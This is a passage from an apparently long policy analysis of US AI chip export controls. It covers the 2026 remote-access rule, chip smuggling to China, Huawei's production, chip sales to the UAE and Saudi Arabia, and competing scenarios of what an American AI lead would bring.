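Renting chips remained legal throughout this period. The bureau had advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia needed a licence to buy advanced chips, a requirement the bureau confirmed in guidance described in CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). But the subsidiary, or its parent in China, could lawfully rent thousands of the same chips from a Malaysian data centre.

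The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule in force since 19 November, restricts such rentals. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre abroad if they know it will provide a "significant volume of computing power" to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. If a data centre takes on such customers later, its owner or operator must get the licence. The bureau will decide applications case by case.

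The threshold is an aggregate total processing performance (TPP) of more than 12,000,000, either in one data centre or in several that work as a unit, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An H200 has a TPP of 15,832, so a customer can use up to 757 of them without triggering the rule. The limit for B200s is about 333.

DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s had a combined TPP of about 32 million, nearly three times the threshold. The final training run for V3 took about 57 days on these chips. It would have taken about five months on 757 H800s, which would stay below the threshold. A laboratory below the threshold can therefore train a model of that size, but it would take much longer and could hardly keep up with today's far larger frontier runs.

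Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or face restrictions on future supplies. The rule exempts the systems that online shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts.

Exporters now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher risk that someone will pass them on. Buyers with headquarters in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports.

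The rule also formally ends the Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights. The government never enforced that control, but without it no export rule applies specifically to weights. The practical effect may be small, because developers of closed models guard their weights for commercial reasons and a licence requirement would not deter a thief.

The bureau justifies the rule by citing military and intelligence threats, such as new weapons, cyber-espionage and disinformation. In 2022 it had also mentioned human rights abuses in China. The rule also does not single out authoritarian states. It restricts rentals by companies from countries under an arms embargo, which leaves out Saudi Arabia because it is not under one, and the five countries with a new licence requirement include Brazil, a democracy.

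The rule quickly affected business. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, cite reports that Nvidia told manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, that data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips, and that banks have suspended loans for related projects. They also point out that, under the rule, Chinese companies may still build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

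### Action in Congress

An agency can withdraw a rule as quickly as it can issue one, so some members of Congress want to put the restrictions into law. In January 2026, the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the bureau clear authority over rented computing power. The MATCH Act would press allied countries to adopt American restrictions on chipmaking machines. Neither bill had become law by early December.

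Both parties support tighter enforcement. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, cited reports that Chinese developers were using American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. The senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, accused Nvidia's chief executive of putting profit before national security (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

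### Evidence of scarcity

The effect of the export controls since 2022 is hard to measure because nobody can observe how China would have developed with free access to American chips, and because the restrictions changed too often to be assessed as a single policy. Chinese laboratories trail the frontier by only a few months. This could mean that the controls failed, or that they kept laboratories with excellent researchers and plentiful electricity from catching up. Evidence on whether chips are scarce in China helps to decide between these explanations.

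Chinese developers say that limited access to computing power holds them back. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told the Chinese news site 36Kr in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In its December 2025 paper on the V3.2 model, DeepSeek attributed the model's narrower knowledge of the world partly to its being trained with less compute than the leading closed models. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers consumed most of his team's compute, while American laboratories could devote far more to research.

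The chip shortage is probably real, although Chinese companies have reasons to exaggerate it, since a shortage can excuse falling behind and support a request for state aid. DeepSeek's admission concerned a weakness in its own product, and Chinese companies have gone to a lot of trouble to get chips. The Wall Street Journal reported that in March 2025 four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, carrying the data they needed to train a model in a data centre there, which suggests they could not easily rent equally good chips at home.

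Later that year the newspaper traced about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to a data centre in Jakarta whose customer was a Shanghai company, INF Tech. At roughly 40,000 TPP each, the chips total about 92 million TPP, nearly eight times the new threshold. The Financial Times, citing people with knowledge of the projects, reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were also training models in Southeast Asia. These rentals were legal at the time. They show that the controls were inconvenient enough for companies to move work abroad, but did not stop the work.

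### Huawei's output

Huawei is the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia, and estimates of its production vary widely. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. He did not publish the calculation, and a low number makes the controls he administers look successful. Three months later Bloomberg, citing unnamed people familiar with Huawei's plans, reported that the company aimed to make about 600,000 of its leading chip, the Ascend 910C, in 2026, roughly twice as many as in 2025. Huawei benefits if customers and foreign governments believe it is expanding production rapidly.

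The number of chips overstates Huawei's position because each is weaker than Nvidia's best. The 910C has a TPP of about 12,800, roughly a third of the B200's. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations estimated in December 2025 that Huawei produced about 5% as much total computing power as Nvidia that year, and that this share would fall to 2% in 2027 because Nvidia was growing faster. He based this on Huawei's published plans and outside estimates of its production. McGuire worked on the controls as a White House official, so he has a reason to want them to succeed, but Huawei would still be far behind if its output were twice his estimate.

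Some of Huawei's output also came from abroad. In 2025 Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported that TSMC had made more than 2 million processor dies (the pieces of silicon that carry the circuits) for Huawei after receiving orders through a front company. He cited government officials. Each 910C contains two dies, so this was enough for about a million chips. Huawei had also stockpiled South Korean high-bandwidth memory before the United States restricted it in December 2024. Huawei's production in 2025 is therefore evidence of gaps in the controls as well as of Chinese self-reliance.

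### Smuggling

The Center for a New American Security, a think tank that recommends more money for enforcement, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The estimate draws on press reports, interviews and other partial evidence. If the 140,000 chips were all H100s, their combined total processing performance (TPP) was about 2.2 billion. SemiAnalysis had estimated legal sales of about a million H20s that year, with a combined TPP of 2.4 billion. On these rough figures, smuggling may have supplied nearly as much raw computing power as legal sales of Nvidia's main chip for China.

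The Office of Senator Cotton cites a Financial Times estimate that sellers in China sold $1 billion of restricted chips within three months in 2025. The newspaper examined sales contracts and company filings and spoke to people involved. The total is what buyers paid, which may include a large premium over Nvidia's price.

Nanos and colleagues at SemiAnalysis give a much higher total. They estimate that the restricted Nvidia chips that have reached China need more than 1.5 gigawatts of power. That is 750,000 to 1 million chips if each draws 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling. SemiAnalysis sells the data behind the estimate, so outsiders cannot fully check it.

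Part of the evidence is public. By value, China records 75 times more imports of Taiwanese servers than Taiwan records in server exports to China, because Taiwan records only a shipment's first destination. The gap includes ordinary servers, which are legal. Prices are stronger evidence. Servers that reached China from Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, which is typical of AI servers. Nanos and colleagues find at least $11 billion of this trade in 2026. At $400,000 for a server with eight AI chips, that would be about 220,000 chips. The rest of their estimate depends on private sources and earlier years.

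Criminal cases are firmer evidence of smuggling but give little indication of its total volume. In March 2026 prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with directing a $2.5 billion scheme to send Supermicro servers to China through a sham company in Southeast Asia. He has pleaded not guilty, and the case does not name Supermicro or its other executives, according to Fortune (2026).

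### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, bought about $2 billion of Nvidia's products, according to a New York Times investigation summarised in Tom's Hardware's *Singapore company alleged to have helped China*. American inspectors who visited its Malaysian data centre in late 2024 found servers still in sealed crates. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls* reports that officials also noticed Megaspeed had imported more chips than its known data centres could hold. The reports of $12 billion that Johnson (2026) mentions in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* refer to deals that a Megaspeed executive, Alice Huang, helped to arrange.

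Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, and the Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation into the company, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). An indictment unsealed on 8 December 2026 accuses a Chinese electronics executive of conspiring on Megaspeed's behalf to divert servers with Nvidia chips to China (PBS News, *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips*, 2026). No court has yet ruled on the charges.

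Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips and that no company could stop smuggling alone (*Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026)). According to congressional committees, he had answered "I do not recall" 138 times in an earlier private interview (PBS News' *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not recall* (2026)).

The bureau's 2024 inspection shows a practical weakness in the controls, whatever the courts decide about Nvidia's customers. Inspectors saw the crates, but Nvidia kept selling to Megaspeed for months. Chips are very hard to find once they have left a warehouse, so some lawmakers want them to transmit their location.

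### Whether controls speed up self-reliance

Critics argue that the controls give Chinese chipmakers a protected market. In his testimony, Huang said that the United States does best when the world builds its AI on American technology. Nvidia would profit from that, but companies that cannot buy from Nvidia do buy from Huawei, which can spend the revenue on research.

China wanted its own chip industry before the controls, however. It set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 and published targets for self-sufficiency the next year. It also discouraged purchases of the H20 and H200 when Washington was willing to allow them. This suggests that Beijing has its own reasons to want a domestic industry, although fear of another American ban is probably one of them.

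Controls on chip exports increase demand for Huawei's chips, but this does not help Huawei much while it cannot make enough to meet the demand it already has. Its Chinese manufacturers lack extreme ultraviolet machines, and high-bandwidth memory is scarce, so controls on machines and memory limit its supply. The objection that export controls help Huawei would be much more convincing if Washington had restricted only chips.

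Users also find Nvidia's chips difficult to replace. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Huawei chips at the government's urging, but had gone back to Nvidia's for training after persistent technical problems.

Chipmaking machines are the most important thing to watch. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team had built a prototype of an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, which had not yet produced working chips. The government wanted it to do so by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. If the team succeeds, the United States will permanently lose much of its ability to limit Chinese chip production. The controls have probably sped up the team's work by making it more urgent, but nobody can say by how many years.

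### Lost sales and retaliation

China provided about $17 billion, or 13%, of Nvidia's revenue in the financial year that ended in January 2025. The H20 ban then led Nvidia to write off $4.5 billion. Yet its total revenue grew by more than 60% over the following year, because customers elsewhere wanted more chips than it could supply. Companies that make chipmaking machines are more exposed to lost sales in China. The country accounted for over a third of ASML's sales in 2024, and ASML doesn't have comparable demand from other buyers for its older machines.

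Chinese retaliation has changed American policy more than the lost sales have. China refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets in cars, weapons and electronics. In late September 2025, Washington extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklists. Ten days later, China announced broad export controls on rare earths. Both governments suspended their measures after the two presidents met. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) set the American suspension to end on 9 November 2026 unless extended.

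China thus gained a concession by threatening to withhold something American industry could not quickly replace. Its commerce ministry again threatened countermeasures the day after the bureau released the remote-access rule, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

Supporters of controls can reply that a state willing to withhold rare earths over chips might also withhold them over Taiwan, so the remedy is to develop other supplies. That is reasonable, but mines and refineries take years to build. Until they open, each new control could lead to pressure that forces Washington to withdraw it or another one.

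### Civilians and the security services

A ban on selling chips to China affects hospitals, universities and start-ups as well as the state. It may affect them more than the state, because an authoritarian government can decide who receives scarce chips and is unlikely to put its security services last. Yang (2026), in *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*, reports that even institutions the United States has blacklisted obtained the chips.

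Repression also needs only a small part of China's chip supply. If Huawei made just 200,000 chips in 2025 and the police received one in twenty, they would have 10,000. A 910C has 128 gigabytes of memory, so a compressed model the size of Kimi K3 would fit on 11 of them, and the police could run about 900 copies. Export controls can't prevent this kind of surveillance, because China already makes enough chips for it.

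The United States could partly spare civilians by licensing sales to particular hospitals or universities, but it has little power to check who uses the chips after they arrive. Rented chips are easier to supervise, and the new rule lets smaller customers rent up to the threshold, which is enough for most medical research. But a security service could rent the same amount through a front company, and it would be up to the data centre's operator to notice.

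## Selling AI chips to the Gulf monarchies

China is both an authoritarian state and America's main rival, so US chip controls on China do not show whether Washington objects to the authoritarianism or the rivalry. The UAE and Saudi Arabia are a better test because they are American partners whose ruling families govern without meaningful elections. If Washington withheld chips because of how governments treat their people, it would refuse to supply both countries, or at least restrict how they use the chips at home. Since May 2025 it has approved large sales to both.

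### The agreements and what followed

When President Trump visited Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the two governments announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the Emirati company G42 would build the campus and run it with American partners. Only large American cloud companies and other approved providers could use its computing power. OpenAI and Oracle are to operate the first phase, a 1-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE.

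Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, who controls G42, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). In return for the chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres.

Accounts differ on how many chips would go to G42, a company under the UAE's ruling family. Reuters reported in May 2025 that a draft agreement would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies. Phenomenal World's *Nvidia in the Gulf* (2026) gives the same total but assigns all of it to G42, five times as many chips as in Reuters' account.

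The first licences for G42 were much smaller. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, issued in November 2025, allowed G42 and the Saudi company Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. Even if each chip is rated only as highly as the weaker B200, 35,000 of them have a total processing performance of about 1.26 billion, over one and a half times what the Diffusion Rule would have allowed most countries up to 2027.

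In July 2026 the US government allowed the UAE to buy advanced chips in bulk. ServerNews' *США разрешили ОАЭ массовые закупки передовых ИИ-чипов* (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that the decision followed Emirati help in the American war with Iran.

A licence permits a purchase but does not show that any chips have arrived. Microsoft gave one of the few public figures for installed chips in November 2025, when it said it had the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100s in the UAE. By total processing performance, that is about 3,000 B200s.

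G42 has finished the campus's first two buildings and is preparing them for use, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. They will provide 200 megawatts. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) describes a planned Saudi expansion that would use up to 84 megawatts for about 27,000 chips, or 3.1 kilowatts each. At that rate, the two Emirati buildings could hold about 64,000 chips and the full campus about 1.6 million.

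Saudi Arabia is at an earlier stage. Its sovereign wealth fund and the state oil company, Aramco, jointly own the AI company Humain. Humain plans more than 6 gigawatts of data centre capacity, and by September 2026 it had begun building the first 100 megawatts of a campus on the Red Sea, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026). It is also expanding its deal with Nvidia by 84 megawatts, 50 of them for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). Qatar may import up to 300,000 chips through 2028, two-thirds of them for American-run data centres, according to iFynx's *Qatar’s 300,000 AI Chips* (2026).

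### What the conditions cover

The published conditions are meant to keep the chips away from China. The UAE promised to prevent the chips from being diverted and to work with Washington to check who uses the computing power. G42 and Humain must meet security and reporting requirements. The official announcements set no limits on how the two governments may use AI on their own people.

American policy towards the Gulf is therefore mainly about China, so nobody should count on Washington to apply export controls wherever rulers are repressive. This doesn't refute the case for keeping advanced AI from authoritarian rulers, because supporters can reply that Washington applies the principle inconsistently.

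Some supporters of controls have made their own exceptions. In July 2025 Wired published a memo in which Amodei told Anthropic's staff that the company would seek investment from the Gulf. He wrote that it was hard to run a business on the principle that no bad person should ever benefit from its success. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund invested two months later. As a minority shareholder, the fund gets a share of the profits but no chips, so its investment does not contradict Amodei's warnings about data centres. However, it gives Qatar's rulers a stake in a leading AI company.

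### Control, wide sales or sales with conditions

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, wrote about this kind of bargaining in *The Emerging Age of AI Diplomacy*. His December 2024 paper on AI exports described three strategies open to Washington.

Under a strategy of control, only a small group of close allies, excluding the Gulf states, would get the best chips and models. Its supporters expect AI to change the balance of power soon, and they do not want the machines that produce it in a country whose government shares only some of America's interests. Winter-Levy warns that a host government could steal a model's weights or seize the data center that holds them. Saudi agents infiltrated Twitter in 2014 and 2015 and stole information, and stealing from a building in their own country would be easier. Egypt seized the Suez Canal in 1956. Another concern is that having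 more countries at the frontier would make it harder for any of them to slow down for safety.

Supporters of selling chips widely expect slow adoption, so they see little value in a short lead. They want American companies to arrive first because customers who have built their services on one company's cloud find it expensive to switch. They also point out that running a model can take fewer advanced chips than training one, so China may soon have something to offer. Winter-Levy notes that they cite Britain's attempt to keep its textile machinery secret during the Industrial Revolution, which mostly made British companies lose foreign customers.

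A strategy of leverage means selling chips in return for concessions. Washington could ask a buyer to register its chips, protect model weights and report accidents. It could also make requests unrelated to AI, such as an end to support for armed groups in civil wars. That request would be relevant to the UAE, which United Nations experts and American lawmakers have accused of arming a militia in Sudan. The UAE denies the accusation.

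There is some evidence that leverage works. Before Microsoft's partnership with G42 went ahead, G42 had reportedly sold its holdings in Chinese companies and removed its Huawei equipment. But the talks were slow, and according to Emirati sources, Chinese officials cited the delay as proof that America was an unreliable partner. Washington can also misjudge the value of what it is selling, and either give up a strategic technology for too few concessions or demand so many that the buyer goes elsewhere.

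The Trump administration has used chip sales as leverage over the Gulf monarchies' policy toward China, while selling on a scale that supporters of wide sales would like. It could have used the same leverage to ask for limits on surveillance or the release of political prisoners.

### Energy and money

The main commercial argument for building data centres in the Gulf is that American companies have chips but struggle to get power. Transformer, a news site on AI policy, describes how regulators blocked Amazon from expanding a data centre next to a nuclear plant, and how Meta reportedly dropped a site after someone found a rare species of bee there. Gulf governments can approve and build power stations quickly. They also have money to invest, and the Emirati agreement includes matching investment in the United States.

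Power is limited in the Gulf too. At full size, the Abu Dhabi campus could use a quarter as much electricity as the whole UAE does now, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). In November 2026 Humain took out loans for 25 megawatts of chips and for grid connections that could serve 1 gigawatt. *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) interprets this as a sign that Saudi Arabia is short of power connections that arrive on time.

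War has also put data centres in the Gulf at risk. Iranian attacks in March 2026 damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Iran later named Stargate UAE as a possible target. The Straits Times reports that the later parts of the Stargate campus will probably be spread over several sites. Officials are considering air defences, underground buildings and, for the most sensitive data, sites inside mountains.

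These arguments support building data centres in the Gulf, but they don't require selling the chips to a Gulf company. An American company could rent land and buy power there while keeping ownership of everything inside the building.

### Toner's assessment

Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), told 80,000 Hours in September 2025 that exchanging American chips for Gulf land and energy was a natural trade. She thought its dangers would depend on who controlled the data centres. People had compared them to American military bases in the region, and she saw few drawbacks if that comparison was accurate and the data centres were fully under American control.

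The more the hosts could own, use or enter the sites, the more she worried. One reason was the hosts' links to China, which include joint military exercises and close ties between leaders. Saudi Arabia had also invested in Zhipu, as Winter-Levy notes. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, makes GLM-5.3.

Toner's other reason was that these governments are autocracies. Freedom House, an American organisation that measures political rights, gives the UAE a score of 18 out of 100. The country bans political parties, holds mass trials of dissidents and persecutes their families. If computing power will determine national power, as some of the companies involved believe, Washington would be handing a great deal of power to royal families whose priority is to keep ruling. Toner found it cynical of OpenAI to present its Emirati project as a contribution to democratic AI.

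Defenders of the sales reply that China would otherwise supply the Gulf. The Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, warns that turning away willing partners because they are not democracies would give China an opening. Toner answers that China cannot make enough chips for itself. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, adds that every chip China sent to the Gulf would leave one fewer for use at home.

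Huawei's planned output supports her answer for large orders. Matching 500,000 of Nvidia's H100s would take about 620,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, slightly more than Huawei reportedly hoped to make in all of 2026. The answer is weaker for small orders, because a few thousand Huawei chips would be enough to run surveillance in a country of about 11 million people, and China could spare those. It may also weaken with time, since CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft* warns that China is rapidly improving its chips and expanding its cloud services abroad.

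### Surveillance at home

Emirati rulers used digital surveillance long before they had advanced chips. Reuters reported in 2019 that former American intelligence officers had helped the UAE hack the phones of activists and journalists. The same year, The New York Times reported, citing American officials, that the Emirati government used ToTok, a popular messaging app, to spy on its users. The Associated Press then found a company record that listed G42 as ToTok's only shareholder. A co-creator of the app denied that it was a spying tool.

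The new data centres could extend that surveillance. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, said the first gigawatt would be enough to connect every Emirati government agency to the world's most advanced models. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) reports that OpenAI has already signed agreements with the Abu Dhabi government for public-sector uses.

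Most of those uses may be harmless, such as answering questions about permits. OpenAI can also refuse requests to track dissidents, if it recognises them and is willing to offend a government that hosts its equipment. No such check exists if an agency runs an open-weight model on chips that G42 owns. Who owns the chips may therefore matter more to the people under surveillance than how many the country has.

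### What Washington could switch off

A Gulf data centre combines several things that Washington could withdraw at different speeds. The timings in the table are estimates.

| What Washington could stop | When the host would feel it | What the host would still have |
|---|---|---|
| Access to closed American models | Within hours | Past answers and any open-weight model |
| American operators and engineers | Within weeks | The staff they have trained |
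| New chip licences | At the next planned delivery | All the chips already delivered |
| Spare parts and repairs | Over several years | A slowly shrinking stock of working chips |

A cloud provider can withdraw access because of surveillance, as Microsoft did in 2025 when it cut off an Israeli military intelligence unit that had used its cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. But the Guardian reported that the unit appeared to have moved the recordings elsewhere before it lost access.

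Chips are much harder to withdraw. Nvidia says its chips have no kill switch, so Washington would have to wait for them to wear out. When Meta trained a model on 16,384 H100s in 2024, faulty processors and memory interrupted training 220 times in 54 days, which is a yearly rate of about 9 faults per 100 chips. If every such fault destroyed a chip and nobody replaced it, three-quarters of the chips would still work after three years. The real decline would be slower because engineers can fix many faults, so withholding spare parts would put little pressure on a buyer in a crisis that lasts weeks.

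In the worst case, the host would seize the site, wipe the servers and install an open-weight model. A GB300 has 288 gigabytes of memory, so six could run a compressed model the size of Kimi K3, and 35,000 could run nearly 6,000 copies. Those copies could read the messages of the UAE's entire population, but the chips would not be enough for the host to keep up with frontier AI for long.

The UAE would lose a lot by seizing the chips, because it has large investments in the United States and relies on American forces for protection against Iran. These ties probably deter a seizure better than any clause in a chip licence. They would deter it less if the UAE found another protector or if its rulers believed that a decisive breakthrough in AI was near.

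The Gulf states also have leverage over the United States. American companies that depend on Gulf data centres would lose computing power in any cut-off and would lobby against it. Lee reports that Gulf funds are discussing joining an OpenAI financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. In 2025 MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company that Sheikh Tahnoun chairs, made a $2 billion investment using a digital currency from a company that the Trump family partly owns. The New York Times found no evidence that anyone had explicitly offered this deal in exchange for the chip agreement. Even without such an exchange, a president whose family profits from Emirati business has a personal reason not to cut the country off.

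Washington's leverage is greatest before the chips ship and before American companies depend on the sites. Washington could keep more of it by licensing chips in small batches and basing each approval on how the host country used the previous batch. The bulk clearance of July 2026 makes this harder to do with the UAE, but Saudi Arabia has built less and still needs most of its chips.

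## Scenarios of what an AI lead over China would bring

Whether the United States should sell chips to China or the Gulf depends partly on what an American lead in AI would achieve. Nobody can observe that in advance, so analysts write scenarios, which are detailed accounts of how events might unfold. Analysts can use a scenario to check whether a set of assumptions fits together, and can compare several to see which assumption changes the outcome most, but they can't learn from scenarios how likely an outcome is. Adding detail makes a future easier to picture but less probable, because each added event also has to happen. If a future requires five independent events, each with an 80% chance, the chance that all five happen is about 33%.

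### Anthropic's two futures

Anthropic's May 2026 policy paper *2028* presents two hypothetical scenarios without giving a probability for either. Anthropic expects AI to transform economies and armies by 2028. It thinks the quality of a country's models will matter most in the competition, and that compute largely determines that quality. Chinese laboratories have talented researchers and plenty of electricity, but Anthropic believes they keep up only by smuggling chips, renting them abroad and distilling American models. If the United States and its allies stopped these practices soon, they might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months.

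In the future Anthropic hopes for, American laboratories release much stronger models in 2028, and China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. American AI runs much of the world economy and helps secure democracies' computer networks. Other countries join the American side because it has better technology, and the United States gains leverage over China on AI safety and trade.

In the other future, Washington leaves the loopholes open or relaxes its controls, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China adopts them faster in its economy and armed forces, and its hackers get into critical infrastructure in most countries. Huawei and Alibaba sell cheap data centres abroad, especially in poorer countries. They can spare the chips because Chinese companies meet part of their own needs with American ones.

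Anthropic proposes tighter controls on smuggling, foreign data centres and chipmaking machines; legal action against large-scale distillation; and government help in exporting American AI. The remote-access rule of November 2026 has since carried out part of this. Each proposal would also help Anthropic's business, by weakening its Chinese competitors, protecting its models from imitation or opening foreign markets. That is a reason to check its premises against evidence from other sources, especially its claim that Chinese laboratories depend on American models.

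Neither scenario describes the end of Communist Party rule in China. Even in the better one, the Party gets the models of 2028 a year or two late. The delay would help Chinese citizens only if something else changed in the meantime, for example if Washington used its leverage on their behalf. The scenario does not mention this, and the benefits it describes go mainly to people in democracies.

The worse future also starts from a gap much like today's. Its harm comes from rapid Chinese adoption, hacking and cheap exports, so the case against a small American lead depends on whether those would follow from such a lead.

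### Ding's objections

Two weeks later, Jeffrey Ding disputed the paper's assumptions in his newsletter, ChinAI. He first challenged its claim that the next two years will decide the competition. In January 2025, Amodei had expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027, and Anthropic later moved the date to 2028. Ding wrote that people had been telling him since 2017 that such AI was two years away. If the effects on national power take ten years or more, a brief delay is less useful, and the risk of hastening a self-sufficient Chinese chip industry becomes a greater concern.

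Forecasts have since moved in Anthropic's favour. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. Until that autumn, the most optimistic of them gave it only an even chance of arriving before 2029. But they changed their dates after a single report on one company, so a government would be unwise to adopt a policy that works only if a particular date is right.

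Ding also rejects the claim that a regime could field new military abilities within weeks. He cites his historical research on slow adoption and notes that Anthropic's source for the claim is a discussion of the war in Ukraine, where armies have cut the time to develop and test weapons to weeks. He thinks people have exaggerated AI's role in that war's drones. His objection is convincing for weapons that must be manufactured, but less so for hacking. Anthropic reports that its Mythos Preview model helped the makers of Firefox fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025, and an attacker could have used the same ability to exploit those bugs.

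Ding concedes some validity to Anthropic's claim that the Party would have had first access to such a model if a Chinese laboratory had built it first. His reason is that Chinese rules require companies to report software flaws to the government, though he considers it unclear whom the rules cover.

The worse scenario assumes that China would adopt AI faster than the United States. Ding replies that Chinese businesses have been slow to adopt earlier technologies such as cloud computing. He adds that China's armed forces share technology, facilities and staff with civilian industry less efficiently than America's do. This is good evidence against a sudden Chinese lead in the economy or on the battlefield, though not in policing.

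His final objection is that Anthropic offers only two futures. A lead of eight months fits neither, but it is within the range Dan Wang gives in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, which puts the American lead at six to nine months. Countries can also lead in different areas. In *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) judge China dominant in raw materials and connected devices and ahead in energy. They judge the G7 countries and their partners dominant in chips, cloud computing and software services, and rate the two sides equal in AI models. Companies also mix the two countries' technology. Ding cites Perplexity, an American company that offers its subscribers a Chinese model.

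Two contrasting futures are enough to show what might depend on chip policy. They cannot show that a government must choose between them.

A reader of the newsletter objected that, apart from one sentence, Ding dismisses the possibility of recursive self-improvement. Ding does say little about what would happen if it made AI progress several times faster. The objection has become more serious since May, because there is now evidence that progress has sped up.

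### How much compute each policy would leave China

Rhodium Group's December 2026 projections estimate the effect of chip policy by comparing all the AI compute installed in the United States with all that Chinese companies can use, in any country.

Under a transactional policy, Chinese companies could rent American chips through the big American cloud providers. Rhodium Group expects the American advantage to peak at 7 times in 2027 and fall to 5 or 3 times by 2030. Under strict enforcement, Washington would restrict remote access, stop smuggling and withdraw the licences for H200 sales. The advantage would reach 12 times in 2027 instead of 6. By 2030 it would be 17 times if China's own chip production grows slowly and 5 times if it grows fast.

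The table converts the 2030 ratios into Chinese compute per 100 units of American compute, which makes the reason for this wide spread easier to see.

| American policy | China's chip production grows slowly | China's chip production grows fast |
|---|---|---|
| Strict enforcement | 6 | 20 |
| Transactional | 20 | 33 |

If the American total is the same in all four cases, access to American chips adds about 14 units to China's supply, and fast growth in China's own production adds about the same amount. US policy and Chinese production would therefore matter about equally. The ratio varies most under strict enforcement because China would then depend almost entirely on its own chips.

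If strict enforcement itself caused Chinese production to grow fast, it would gain nothing by 2030, because China would have 20 units of compute, the same as under a transactional policy with slow growth. If production is going to grow fast anyway, strict enforcement still reduces China's compute from 33 units to 20. The projected benefit of controls therefore depends heavily on whether they speed up China's self-reliance, and the evidence so far is that they add to an effort China had already begun.

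Rhodium thinks the most likely outcome is an inconsistent middle course between the two policies, because Washington fears Chinese retaliation and the president's advisers disagree. Strict enforcement would also leave China with the chips it already has, including the large number that Nanos and colleagues think have reached it despite the controls.

An advantage in compute produces a smaller advantage in research speed, because some research cannot be done in parallel. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese one, and that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast if their models are equally good. These figures imply that research speed rises with roughly the square root of compute. Doubling America's compute advantage from 6 to 12 times would then increase its relative research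 speed by only about 40%. The number of AI systems a country can run at once rises in direct proportion to its compute, so the larger advantage would matter more for deploying AI than for developing it.

### Whether self-improvement makes a lead decisive

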